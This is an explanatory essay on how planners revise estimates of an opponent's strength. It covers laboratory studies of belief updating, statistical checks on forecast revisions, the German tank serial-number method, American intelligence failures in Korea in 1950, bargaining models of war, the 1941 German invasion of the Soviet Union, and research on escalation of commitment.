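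In all of this the hidden fact does not change, but an opponent can change during a campaign. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) studies whether people notice such changes and gives two business examples. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers turning to X-ray manufacturing, believed the shift was fundamental and moved a lot of resources into the technology, but the shift never came. Schwinn, an American bicycle maker, dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and eventually went bankrupt.

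In their experiment, a computer drew balls from a mostly red urn, but before each draw it might switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Forty people at the University of Chicago each watched 18 sequences of ten balls and, after every ball, gave the probability that the switch had happened. The researchers varied the chance of a switch before each draw (2%, 5%, 10% or 20%) and the proportion of balls in each urn that were its main colour (60%, 75% or 90%), and told participants both values.

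Massey and Wu expected people to react to the balls and neglect the system that produced them. That would mean relatively too little reaction where switches are common and the balls informative, and relatively too much where switches are rare and the balls tell little. Their results after a blue ball, for the two extremes, were these median changes in probability:

| Setting | Change under Bayes' rule | Actual change |
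|---|---|---|
| Unstable and precise (20% switches, 90% urns) | 0.231 | 0.116 |
| Stable and noisy (2% switches, 60% urns) | 0.056 | 0.022 |

People moved too little in both settings, and in 11 of the 12 settings overall, so the popular summary that people "overreact in stable, noisy settings" claims more than these figures show. The shortfall was smaller in the stable setting (3 points against 12), but not as a share of the correct change. The model that Massey and Wu fitted to the answers supports the summary better. In it, people gave the chance of a switch about 1.7 times its proper weight when it was 2% and half its proper weight when it was 20%. They gave the balls 1.8 times their proper weight when the urns were noisiest and 0.8 times when the urns were most precise. Practice helped a little in the first few sequences and hardly at all after that.

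A planner is probably in most danger when an opponent is mobilising fast and there is a clear sign that it has happened. During a long, quiet siege with poor reports, the greater risk is reading too much into a single report. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, likewise predict overreaction when the situation is complex and the evidence noisy.

How a commander words the question may also affect how far the estimate moves. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information and asked them either to infer the hidden state or to forecast an outcome. Participants revised their beliefs too little when inferring and too much when forecasting. A staff might therefore be slow to accept that the garrison is strong, yet overcorrect its forecast of when the town will fall. None of the participants had a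 plan or a reputation that depended on their first answer, so the experiments leave out much of what keeps real commanders from revising their estimates.

### Two checks on a record of revisions

Researchers know the correct answer in a laboratory experiment, but nobody knows the correct probability that an army is strong. Analysts can still check whether a series of estimates changes as it should.

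If a planner can predict today that next week's estimate will be higher, the planner should raise the estimate today. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this into a test: each revision should be uncorrelated with the revisions before it. He applied it to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests, so upward revisions tended to follow upward ones. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, thought the pattern could reflect a dislike of large, rapid changes because they look inconsistent. *Economic Forecasts*, a study in the journal World Economics, looked at 14 major economies from 1990 onwards and found revisions so smooth that forecasters didn't call a recession until fairly late in the year it happened.

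Large revisions are not a fault in themselves. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, found that the US government made large revisions to its national output figures, but that nobody could have predicted them from what was known at the time.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) provides the other check. Movement is the sum of the squared revisions, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule from a correct prior, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. For example, the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads starts at 1/4, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0 and movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, so movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Each case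 happens half the time, so average movement is 3/16, which matches the fall in uncertainty from 3/16 to 0.

Here is a planner's weekly probability that the opponent is strong, ending in week 6 when captured documents settle the matter:

| Week | P(strong) | Revision | Revision × previous revision | Revision squared | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | | | | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.30 | +0.10 | | 0.0100 | 0.21 |
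| 2 | 0.45 | +0.15 | 0.0150 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 |
| 3 | 0.55 | +0.10 | 0.0150 | 0.0100 | 0.2475 |
| 4 | 0.70 | +0.15 | 0.0150 | 0.0225 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.85 | +0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |
| 6 | 1.00 | +0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.09 | 0.11 | down 0.16 |

For Nordhaus's check, the products in the fourth column should average about zero over a long record, but here all five are positive. Dividing their total by the sum of the squares of the first five revisions (0.0875) gives about 1, so the best guess for each revision was that it would equal the one before. On the other check, movement was 0.11, only about 70% of the 0.16 by which uncertainty fell. Both checks suggest that the planner revised the estimate too slowly.

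A planner who overreacts might instead record 0.20, 0.50, 0.25, 0.60, 0.30, 0.70, 1.00. This series starts and ends in the same places, but its movement is 0.615, nearly four times the fall in uncertainty, and four of its five products of successive changes are negative. Real forecasters can also overreact. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified.

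A planner who follows Bayes' rule perfectly could have produced the same table, so the table doesn't prove that this planner revised too slowly. Suppose a weak garrison would surrender sooner or later and a strong one never would. Every week without a surrender then makes "strong" a little more probable. If the garrison is strong, which happens one time in five, the planner's estimate can rise by exactly the steps in the table. The other four times, it rises until the garrison surrenders, then drops straight to zero. The revisions look predictable to someone who sees only the campaign that went badly, but in week 1 the planner couldn't have known that the surrender wouldn't come.

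That is why Augenblick and Rabin conclude that a single record can never show too little movement. It can show too much, but only in extreme cases. With a starting probability of 0.2, the cutoff for 95% confidence under their formula is movement of about 2.2. The jumpy planner's 0.615 is well below that. A planner's estimate would have to swing between 0.2 and 0.8 seven times to exceed it.

The usual way to apply the test is to pool many records and compare the averages, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest doing so only when total movement is at least 3. A planner who starts each campaign at 0.2 and updates perfectly averages 0.16 of movement per campaign, so reaching 3 takes about 19 campaigns. Even then, the test can't detect a mistake in a revision that starts from exactly 0.5, where our planner stood after the first surprise. The test also requires probabilities, so a record of expected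 victory dates is usable only if it states the uncertainty around each date.

Nordhaus's check has a similar weakness when the world changes. *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, a 2024 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, makes the point that even fully informed, rational forecasters can make predictable errors if the rules change. An army that never fights 19 campaigns could instead pool its forecasts on smaller questions, such as whether a bridge will be open by Friday. But forecasts about the same campaign tend to go wrong together, so a hundred of them may provide far less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

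## Estimating an opponent who hides strength and is also learning

A real opponent chooses much of what the planner sees, whereas the examples so far have treated its strength as a fact to discover, like the colour of chips in a bag. The opponent can hide a division in a forest or light fires in an empty camp, and it also studies the planner's moves. So it makes sense to start with evidence that the opponent produces for its own purposes and would find hard to change.

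### Counting tanks by their serial numbers

German arms factories marked nearly everything they made so the army could trace faulty parts and order the right spares. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how analysts at the American embassy in London began to estimate German production from these markings in early 1943.

Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the Allies capture four, numbered 12, 31, 47 and 60. The factory has made at least 60 tanks, and probably more. The uncaptured numbers below 60 fall into gaps of 11, 18, 15 and 12, which average 14. If the four captures are a random sample, the gap above 60 should be about as long as the gaps below it, because nothing distinguishes one gap from another. Adding 14 to 60 gives an estimate of 74 tanks.

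In general, let m be the highest number and k the number of tanks captured. Below m there are m − k unseen numbers in k gaps, so the average gap is (m − k)/k, or m/k − 1. Adding that to m gives

total ≈ m + m/k − 1 = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

For m = 60 and k = 4, the estimate is 60 × 1.25 − 1 = 74. It doesn't depend on the other three serial numbers. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) calls this the best linear unbiased estimator, which means that it varies the least among weighted sums of the serial numbers that are right on average.

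With only four captured tanks, the estimate can be far from the true total. If the factory had made 100 tanks, four random captures would all be numbered 60 or lower about one time in eight. That chance doesn't fall to 5% until the total reaches about 125. With 20 captured tanks and a highest number of 60, the estimate would be 62, and the chance would fall to 5% at a total of about 68.

Real German serial numbers had gaps. Each type of tank had its own series, and a central authority allotted bands of numbers within it to the manufacturers. A manufacturer that changed models skipped to the next block of 100. The analysts noticed that 37% of their Mark I numbers came from the bottom quarter of a block and only 18% from the top quarter. Full blocks would have given roughly equal shares, so they used the difference to work out how many numbers the factories had skipped.

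Shortly before D-Day, Allied intelligence heard rumours that Germany was building large numbers of a new tank, the Panther. The Western Allies had only two to examine. Each rubber tyre on their wheels carried the number of the mould that made it. Among about 20 tyres from one maker, the highest mould number was 77 and the average gap between numbers was about 3, so analysts estimated that the maker had 80 moulds. They used British manufacturers' figures for how many tyres a mould could produce, allowed for spares, and estimated that Germany built 270 Panthers in February 1944. German records later showed 276. The match must be partly luck because the calculation needed so many guesses, but the analysts were right that the armies should expect far more Panthers than they had planned for.

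Ruggles and Brodie also compared three monthly estimates for all tanks with the figures that British and American intelligence had accepted in August 1942:

| Tanks built per month | Actual (German records) | Estimated from serial numbers | Estimated by conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

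Estimates from serial numbers were 39% too high in the first month but within 10% in the other two. Conventional intelligence estimates were between four and a half and eight times the true figures. Reports from agents and prisoners were so contradictory that analysts could find support for almost any figure, so they chose whatever seemed reasonable. Enormous figures seemed reasonable after Germany's quick victories in Poland and France, as they later did to Americans who feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union in the late 1950s.

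The serial-number method also produced large errors. Its estimates of German assault guns were 71% too low for 1942 and 62% too low for 1943, mostly because the men who collected markings in the field neglected these vehicles. For June and July 1944 the analysts estimated 18,000 V-1 flying bombs, when the Germans had probably completed no more than 6,000. The analysts had counted components, which the factories were making in those numbers, but there was too little sheet metal to assemble them. In both cases other evidence conflicted with the estimates at the time. The estimates for guns pointed to the true number of assault guns, and the Germans were launching far fewer bombs than the components implied. Such a conflict is worth investigating even when one method has the better record.

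The formula also requires the captured tanks to be a fair sample of all the tanks. German commanders could not choose which tanks the Allies captured, or at least had higher priorities. An opponent who can choose what to show makes the sample misleading.

### Chinese troops in Korea, autumn 1950

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By October a United Nations force under General Douglas MacArthur, most of it American and South Korean, had broken the invading army and was driving north towards the Yalu River, the border with China. On 3 October the Chinese government warned, through the Indian ambassador, that it would send troops if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, the old boundary between North and South. The Americans crossed it, and within days Chinese troops were crossing the Yalu.

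South Korean soldiers captured the first Chinese prisoner on 25 October. Far East Command, MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo, called the early prisoners' accounts of Chinese intervention "unconfirmed and thereby unaccepted", according to the U.S. Army's *The Big Question*, a chapter of its official history. The estimates then rose as follows, with the last figure from Cohen (1988), in *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950*:

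| Date | American estimate of Chinese troops in Korea | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November | 16,500 in contact, possibly 34,000 in all | at least 180,000 |
| 8 November | 30,000 to 40,000 (CIA); 76,800 (Far East Command) | between 180,000 and 300,000 |
| 24 November | about 45,000 to 70,000 | about 300,000 |
| 30 November | nearly 210,000 | about 300,000 |

Two errors account for most of the November underestimate. American charts showed 12 Chinese divisions when there were 30, and the Department of the Army assumed 6,300 men in each when a full division had about 10,000. Twelve divisions of 6,300 come to about 76,000 men, which is a quarter of the real total and lower than either error would have produced alone.

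The Chinese disguised the size of their armies, each about 30,000 men, by giving them code names that made them sound small. The 38th Army, for example, became the "54th Unit". Prisoners identified it correctly, but American intelligence officers at first took it for a fragment of that army and later for a single division. On 5 November they counted three such units as 27,000 men, when three full armies would have had about 90,000.

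The CIA's *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea* (8 November 1950) assumed that each Chinese division had sent only about a battalion, and that these battalions had been combined into makeshift divisions. On that assumption, each newly identified division added a few hundred men to the estimate instead of 10,000, so analysts could accept every prisoner's story and hardly change the total. By 23 November the Americans facing the western part of the front had 96 prisoners, who between them had named six armies. Six armies of three full divisions each come to 180,000 men, which is almost exactly how many were there. The Americans had no test that could tell a whole division from a battalion, and until they had one, they treated the smaller estimate as the safe one.

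They put more trust in aircraft, and on 24 November MacArthur announced that reconnaissance along the whole length of the Yalu had shown little sign of military activity. But Chinese soldiers marched at night and hid before dawn. If a unit had to move by day, every man was to stand still when a plane appeared, on pain of being shot. Pilots would have seen little whether there were 60,000 men below them or 300,000, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. The Air Force was also short of photo interpreters and sent its reconnaissance planes mainly over bombing targets. Cohen points out that Far East Command tracked the build-up in Manchuria, on the Chinese side of the river, far better than it tracked the troops its own soldiers were fighting. In early November it estimated the regular forces in Manchuria at 415,000 or more, which was a good reason to doubt any low estimate for Korea.

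#### The first attack and the lull

In the first contact, between 25 October and 6 November, the Chinese shattered several South Korean regiments and nearly annihilated an American battalion. Then they broke off and disappeared behind a screen of North Korean troops.

The American commanders mostly took the withdrawal as good news. Staff officers thought the Chinese had come to protect the power stations along the Yalu and would now dig in. On 18 November, the intelligence officer of X Corps, in the east, reported that the enemy seemed to have finished delaying operations and was withdrawing north again. The CIA had already judged the fighting to be an interim operation with limited aims. Eighth Army, in the west, expressed less and less concern about full-scale intervention in its daily reports from about 10 November until it attacked on the 24th.

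Peng Dehuai, the Chinese commander, later wrote that he had deliberately shown weakness to make his enemy arrogant and lure him forward. Generals writing memoirs tend to describe pauses as planned, so the claim needs some corroboration. Cohen finds it in China's mass mobilisation at home, which is hard to reconcile with a limited operation or a mere warning. Even without knowing Peng's intentions, the planners could have seen that the lull was weak evidence, because a beaten army and an army preparing a larger attack would both have broken contact.

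The attack also gave the Chinese a chance to learn how the Americans fought. China used many former Nationalist soldiers, captured in its civil war, in the first offensive and kept tougher troops for the second. An American officer who judged the whole Chinese army by the men he met in October was working from a sample that China had deliberately biased.

#### A wrong number and a wrong model

The Americans misjudged China's intentions as well as its numbers. In its estimate of 8 November, the CIA judged that China could send as many as 350,000 troops within 30 to 60 days, and that a powerful assault could force the UN to retreat. The Americans therefore had a fair idea of what China could do, but the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington wrongly expected it to hold back because they thought full intervention would mean a world war.

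Far East Command worried more about Chinese fighting power than about intentions, and Cohen considers its misjudgment of that power the more serious mistake. It pictured the Chinese army as a larger and worse-equipped version of the North Korean one. Bombing had cut the supplies of North Korean divisions to as little as a tenth of the 200 tons a day they needed, so a Chinese division with no trucks and nine light howitzers looked even more vulnerable. But the Chinese army had strengths that an accurate troop count would not have revealed. It carried little, so aircraft had less to destroy. Its soldiers slipped around positions at night and attacked from close range. It had no radios below the regiment, so there was hardly any tactical signals traffic to intercept.

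On 7 November MacArthur told the Joint Chiefs that only an offensive could measure the enemy's strength accurately. The offensive did reveal that strength, because the Chinese struck in full force two or three days after it began. Far East Command tripled its estimate in the last days of November. By then the US 2nd Infantry Division was taking losses that would reach a third of its men, and over the next two months the UN forces retreated about 200 miles.

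In places, information was easier to get. Officers of the 1st Marine Division, in the east, thought what Korean villagers told them was worth far more than the results of their own patrols, but Eighth Army made much less use of villagers' reports. The marines' commander, General Oliver Smith, wanted to concentrate his scattered division and build up a base before he went further. The delay annoyed his superior, but it was a sensible response to an opponent of unknown size.

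### A reasonable gamble that ends in war

China's warning of 3 October was true, but Far East Command thought it was probably "diplomatic blackmail". A government with no intention of fighting would also have had good reason to send the same message, so the message alone could not show whether China intended to fight.

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war wastes lives and money, there should always be some division of the disputed prize that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may fail to agree on one because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has a motive to misrepresent them. A weak state gains by looking strong, while a strong state that would like to prove its strength may have to hide its forces because showing them would let the other side prepare.

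A small model shows how this leads to war. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A weak opponent wins a war with probability 0.3, so fighting is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to it, and it accepts any offer of 0.2 or more. A strong opponent wins with probability 0.6, so it accepts only 0.5 or more. The planner can't tell which one it faces, believes the opponent is strong with probability 0.2, and makes a single final offer.

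An offer of 0.5 is safe, because either opponent will take it, and it leaves the planner with 0.5. An offer of 0.2 leaves 0.8 if the opponent is weak. If the opponent is strong it refuses, and the planner goes to war with a 0.4 chance of winning, which is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. On average the low offer yields

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

That is well above 0.50, so the planner should make the low offer. If p is the probability that the opponent is strong, the low offer is worth 0.8 − 0.5p and remains the better choice until p reaches 0.6. If a war would reduce the planner's payoff by 0.2 instead of 0.1, this break-even point drops to 0.5.

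Out of 100 planners in this position, 80 settle on excellent terms and 20 end up at war with a strong opponent. Those 20 get 0.3 when they could have had 0.5, and they will look foolish to critics, but they made the same choice on the same evidence as the other 80. Fighting a strong opponent therefore doesn't prove that the estimate was bad. A government that punishes every planner who ends up in such a war will teach its planners to make generous offers to everyone.

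But under the model, a planner is excused only if 0.2 was a fair reading of the evidence. The commanders in Korea had prisoners from six Chinese armies and a count of more than 400,000 regulars just across the river. If they had taken this evidence seriously, they could hardly have treated a large Chinese force as a remote possibility.

### What refusals and battles reveal

The planner makes one offer in the model, but in an actual war the two sides can keep negotiating while they fight. The planner can then learn something about the opponent's strength from each refusal and each battle.

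A refusal of a low offer doesn't prove that an opponent is strong, because a weak opponent may also refuse, hoping that the planner will think it is strong and offer more. If a weak opponent refuses one time in four and a strong one always refuses, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises P(strong) from 0.2 to 0.5. Suppose a battle follows and, for simplicity, that each type of opponent is as likely to win it as to win the war, with probability 0.6 if strong and 0.3 if weak. If the opponent wins, the likelihood ratio is 2 and P(strong) rises to 0.67.

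| After | P(strong) | Value of offering 0.2 | Value of offering 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| A refused offer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| A lost battle | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The values are calculated as if each new offer were final, so a weak opponent has no reason left to bluff, and they exclude losses already suffered in the battle. The planner should try the low offer again after the refusal, but offer half after the lost battle. If the planner had won the battle, P(strong) would have dropped to 0.36, and the low offer would look better than before the battle.

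The opponent also learns from how the planner responds. If the planner raised its offer after every refusal, and neither side lost anything by waiting, a weak opponent would learn to refuse every time, and refusals would no longer indicate strength. Fighting between offers discourages this bluff, because a weak opponent expects to lose most of the battles. *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (Powell, 2004) models a war along these lines. The side that lacks information makes a series of improving offers. Weaker opponents settle early, and only the stronger ones hold out for the later offers.

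Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, compares what opponents learn from negotiating with what they learn from fighting. Negotiating behavior is easier to manipulate, since a government can refuse an offer in order to mislead but can't choose to win a battle. Even so, the sides in Slantchev's model learn more from making and refusing offers than from fighting. They use both, and they normally settle before either has won outright, once they would learn too little from further fighting to justify it.

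Both writers expect the two sides' estimates to move closer together, and the example above shows why that matters. At the start, the planner estimates its own chance of winning at 0.64 (an average of 0.7 and 0.4, weighted by the probability of each opponent). A strong opponent estimates its own chance at 0.6. These add up to 1.24, although at most one side can win. Their combined losses from war would be 0.2, so they can find a division that both prefer to fighting only if their estimates add up to less than 1.2. After the refused offer, the planner's estimate falls to 0.55 and the sum to 1.15, so such a division exists. The planner still risks the low offer because the opponent might be weak. The two sides settle only after the lost battle, so some fighting can continue even once their estimates are close enough for peace.

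In Korea, the estimates settled only after both sides had believed they were about to win and found that they weren't, all within ten weeks. On 24 November 1950 MacArthur was promising an early end to the war. On 29 December the Joint Chiefs told him that the Chinese appeared able to drive the UN out of Korea altogether, which many American commanders by then expected. The Chinese had hoped for that, but in early February 1951 Peng told Mao that a quick victory was not in sight.

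In *Learning from the Battlefield*, Weisiger (2016) tested the theory on wars between states, using data on when each country suffered its battle deaths. Wars were more likely to end in a settlement after more extensive fighting, which should have revealed more about relative strength. Countries that had done worse than they could have expected at the outset were more likely to make concessions. Politically vulnerable leaders were less willing to make them, perhaps because some preferred to gamble on a late recovery that would save their position.

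These results are consistent with governments learning from fighting, but the data cover deaths and settlements, and nobody has a weekly record of what each government believed. Heavy losses can also end a war by exhausting a country that has learned nothing new about its opponent. The finding about countries that did worse than expected compares results with expectations instead of only counting deaths. That makes it harder to explain by exhaustion alone, so it is probably the better evidence of the two.

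### When neither side can trust a settlement

If fighting reveals strength, it is hard to explain why some wars last much longer than a year or two, since by then the two sides should know most of what there is to know. In Korea, the armistice talks began in July 1951 and the fighting continued for two more years, while the front barely moved. The main dispute was whether prisoners had to go home against their will, and more battles could hardly settle that by revealing who was stronger.

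In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell's (2006) main objection to explanations based on hidden information is that they often account poorly for prolonged wars. He argues that many wars happen because one side can't trust the other to keep a bargain. The danger is greatest when power is about to shift quickly. A state that will be much stronger next year can promise not to use its new strength, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger.

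The same numbers can illustrate this even when nothing is hidden. Both sides know that the opponent would win a war with probability 0.3 today and 0.6 from next year onwards. The prize is worth 1 a year for ten years. If the planner fights now, it has a 0.7 chance of keeping the prize for all ten years, and the war costs a tenth of the total, so fighting is worth 7 − 1 = 6. If it settles, it keeps 0.8 this year. From next year the opponent will insist on half, so the planner gets 0.5 a year for nine years, for a total of 5.3. Even if the opponent gave up its entire share in the first year, the planner would get only 5.5. The planner therefore attacks, even though its estimate of the opponent is exactly right.

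If a war began because the planner thought a strong opponent was weak, a better estimate may be enough to end it. If it began because neither side trusted the other's promises, the planner may learn exactly how strong the opponent is and still not trust any agreement enough to sign it. The planner would then do better to look for a way to make an agreement hold, such as a buffer zone or a third country's troops on the border, than to collect more intelligence about the opponent's strength.

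Learning can still end some of these wars, because a preventive war is worth fighting only if it can be won. Suppose the first battles show that the opponent's chance of winning today is 0.4 rather than 0.3, while its chance next year is still 0.6. Fighting on is now worth 5.0, and settling is worth 5.2 (0.7 this year plus 4.5 over the next nine years). The planner should now settle, even though it trusts the opponent no more than before.

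## Why committed leaders revise too little, and what corrects it

The German high command had much less excuse in 1941 than MacArthur's staff, who could at least say that the Chinese had hidden from them. Seven weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union, Franz Halder, the chief of the Army General Staff, wrote in his diary that the Germans had underestimated their enemy, and he gave the numbers. The army kept attacking for nearly four more months.

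### The German invasion of the Soviet Union, 1941

This was a war of annihilation, as Hitler told his senior commanders on 30 March 1941, almost three months before it began. He said it would be a race war in which the usual rules did not apply, and that they were to eliminate Communist officials and the educated class. Megargee, in *Rejecting Catastrophe*, found no hint in any contemporary source that the officers resisted. The SS, the police and the regular army killed Jews, Communists, disabled people and anyone they suspected of helping partisans. Huge numbers of prisoners of war died of hunger, cold and abuse, and by the spring of 1942 millions of Soviet citizens were dead.

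The racism behind these orders also shaped the estimate. The generals thought the Soviet population inferior and the Soviet state rotten, so they expected one heavy defeat to bring it down. The killing then made a collapse less likely. Some people had welcomed the Germans as liberators from Stalin, but soon found them even worse.

Germany planned to destroy the Soviet armies west of the Dvina and Dnieper rivers, after which it expected the regime to fall, leaving only the occupation. German intelligence reported that the Soviets lacked the reserves to replace those armies. The generals expected the campaign to take 11 to 14 weeks, including a three-week pause to resupply, and to end by the end of September. They put the Red Army at 2 million men, but it had more than 5 million by the day of the invasion, 22 June. They also overestimated the number of units in the western districts by 30 to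 50%, so they expected to trap far more of the army near the border than was there. Germany had barely enough men and supplies for a short campaign, and almost nothing in reserve if the estimate was wrong.

The German leaders' estimates and choices over the next six months were:

| Date in 1941 | Estimate | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 July | Halder thinks the campaign "has been won inside of fourteen days"; Hitler says much the same | Staffs start planning for the period after victory |
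| 14 July | Hitler believes victory is close | He shifts arms production from the army to the air force and navy |
| 23 July | Halder expects to be in Moscow and Leningrad in a month and the Caucasus oil region by early November | The advance continues |
| 6 August | A staff paper by Walter Warlimont says the army will not reach its final line this year | Hitler and the generals argue over where to attack next |
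| 11 August | Halder notes that the Germans expected about 200 divisions and have counted 360 | The advance continues |
| 1 September | An assessment approved by Hitler accepts that the Soviet Union may survive the year | Its defeat becomes the top priority for 1942, and the army prepares to attack Moscow |
| 7 November | Hitler admits that the farthest objectives are out of reach in 1941 | The army waits for the mud to freeze |
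| 13 November | Halder tells a conference at Orsha that the enemy is "not yet destroyed" | The attack resumes on 15 November |
| Early December | Intelligence thinks the Soviets are too exhausted to attack | The Soviets attack, and on 8 December Hitler orders the army onto the defensive |

The July estimate did lasting damage because people acted on it. As *A Time For Decisions* describes, the army cancelled orders for any item with more than six months' stock and cut back all weapons except tanks and anti-tank guns. It expected to disband about fifty divisions and send half a million men back to industry. Hitler did not issue a new armaments directive in the army's favour until 10 January 1942, five months after Halder's count. By then the general in charge of replacements was telling his officers that he would have to take 600,000 men out of the factories.

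#### A revised count and an unrevised plan

The estimate that Halder corrected in his entry of 11 August was wrong in two ways. By Megargee's figures, the Soviets had 401 divisions on 1 August, after raising 144 new ones and losing 46, so they must have started with about 303. The Germans' figure of 200 was therefore roughly 100 too low on the first day, and the Soviets had added nearly 100 more since. Better intelligence could have corrected the initial undercount, but the later growth contradicted the plan's assumption that the Soviets couldn't replace their losses.

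Halder wrote that if the Germans smashed a dozen divisions, "the Russians simply put up another dozen". Yet he still believed that one more defeat would finish the Soviet Union, and so did most of his colleagues. They argued at length in August about whether to strike at Moscow or at Leningrad and Ukraine, but not about whether another offensive could end the war.

Victories then made the belief harder to shake. The Germans took more than 600,000 prisoners around Kiev in September and 685,000 on the way to Moscow in October. Eduard Wagner, the army's chief supply officer, wrote on 5 October that the war would be mostly over once the army was east of Moscow, and that the Soviet system might collapse. Capturing so many prisoners was good evidence that the Germans could still win battles, but much weaker evidence of a coming collapse, because the Soviets had called up another 5.3 million men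 by 1 July and could lose men on that scale without running out. Wagner changed his mind within three weeks, after rain had turned the roads to mud.

Early November may have been the last reasonable time to stop and dig in. The average infantry division was down to 65% of its strength and the average armoured division to 35%. The CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point* cites figures Halder noted on 18 November, which show that the army had lost 30% of the 500,000 cars and trucks it started with and that another 55% needed repair. If both percentages are shares of the original fleet, about one vehicle in seven still worked.

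Halder nevertheless sent the army's chiefs of staff a map of how far they should advance in the coming weeks. They had not yet reached Moscow, and even the line marked "minimum" ran at least 250 km east of it. At Orsha everyone objected, including his own staff. The officers from the northern and southern army groups wanted to halt for the winter, and those from the centre thought they might try for Moscow but nothing more. Halder gave some ground, but insisted that they all keep attacking until mid-December. When the central group's supply officer explained how precarious his position was, Halder told him that he was right to be anxious, but that conducting a war also takes a little luck.

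The attack stalled in early December. The Soviets had meanwhile assembled, unnoticed, twice as many men as the Germans at the points they meant to attack. The German field commanders wanted to pull back, but the army had prepared no positions in the rear and lacked the fuel, trucks and horses to move its heavy weapons, and much of its winter clothing was in depots in Poland. Hitler ordered the troops to hold, and Megargee thinks this arguably saved them. If so, holding was the right choice in December only because the better options of the autumn were no longer available.

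#### "We knew that from the start"

As the plan failed, its makers began to remember it differently. According to the assessment of 1 September, the high command had "always calculated" that the Soviet Union might survive the year. Wagner wrote in October that everyone had known since the end of 1940 that the war would be long and hard. On 23 November Halder told his staff that they could not fully destroy the enemy that year, and added, "Naturally we knew that from the start."

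The July records contradict this. Nobody who had always expected a second year of fighting would have started cutting the army's weapons production in the fourth week. A year earlier, in July 1940, Hitler had told his generals that the whole campaign made sense only if they smashed the Soviet state in a single blow, and that stopping over the winter might be dangerous, according to the Department of the Army's *The German Campaign in Russia* (1955).

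Some of this evidence needs care, because Halder edited his diary heavily after the war and also wrote one of the monographs on which the American study draws. But he left in the boast of 3 July, and he had no obvious reason to invent it. The production orders are even better evidence, because they went to other offices and had effects that others recorded.

### What the experiments found

Racial contempt and two years of easy victories explain much of the German behaviour. Psychologists have proposed a more ordinary cause, escalation of commitment, which could affect anyone in charge of a failing plan. People put more into the plan because they have already invested in it or are responsible for it.

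*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the founding experiment, in which 240 business students played an executive at a company with falling income. Some chose which of two product lines, consumer or industrial, would receive $10 million in extra funding. The others read that someone else had chosen. All then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had either recovered or kept losing money, and divided a further $20 million between the two lines. Those who had picked a line and watched it fail gave it about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave the previously chosen line about $9 million. The company's prospects were the same whoever had made the first choice, so personal responsibility seemed to explain the difference.

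Later attempts to replicate this result have been less successful. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) used a Polish translation of the same story with 365 people. Participants gave more money to the product line that was doing better, and who had chosen it at the start made no detectable difference. The interaction Staw had found between responsibility and bad news had a p-value of 0.70. People who were good with numbers or inclined to reflect behaved no differently from the rest.

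This failed replication deserves weight because its sample was 50% larger than Staw's, but it differed from the original experiment in one way that may matter. Staw had the students who made the first choice write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left this out, partly because writing about a choice also makes it easier to remember. An official who has defended a plan in memos and meetings resembles Staw's students more than people who clicked on an option in an online survey.

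FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate the study, lists the failed Polish replication and a mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support for Staw. The effect probably exists under some conditions, but nobody is yet sure which.

The evidence on sunk costs is somewhat firmer. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports an experiment in which people worked to earn entry to a lottery and could then swap it for one that was plainly better. Even so, 23% kept the original. Ordinary attachment to things one owns accounted for only about a third of the effect. Still, most people swapped, and the participants had no career or reputation at stake.

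*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled over 160 studies from more than 35 years of research. Escalation was more common when people had already spent money or time, were responsible for the first decision, or felt that failure threatened their self-image. It was less common when they had information about other uses for the money. Among organisational factors, agency problems, in which the decision-maker's interests differ from the organisation's, had the strongest link to escalation. Journals may favour positive results, which would bias a review like this, and Staw's experiment has replicated poorly, so the list of factors is probably more reliable than the size of their effects.

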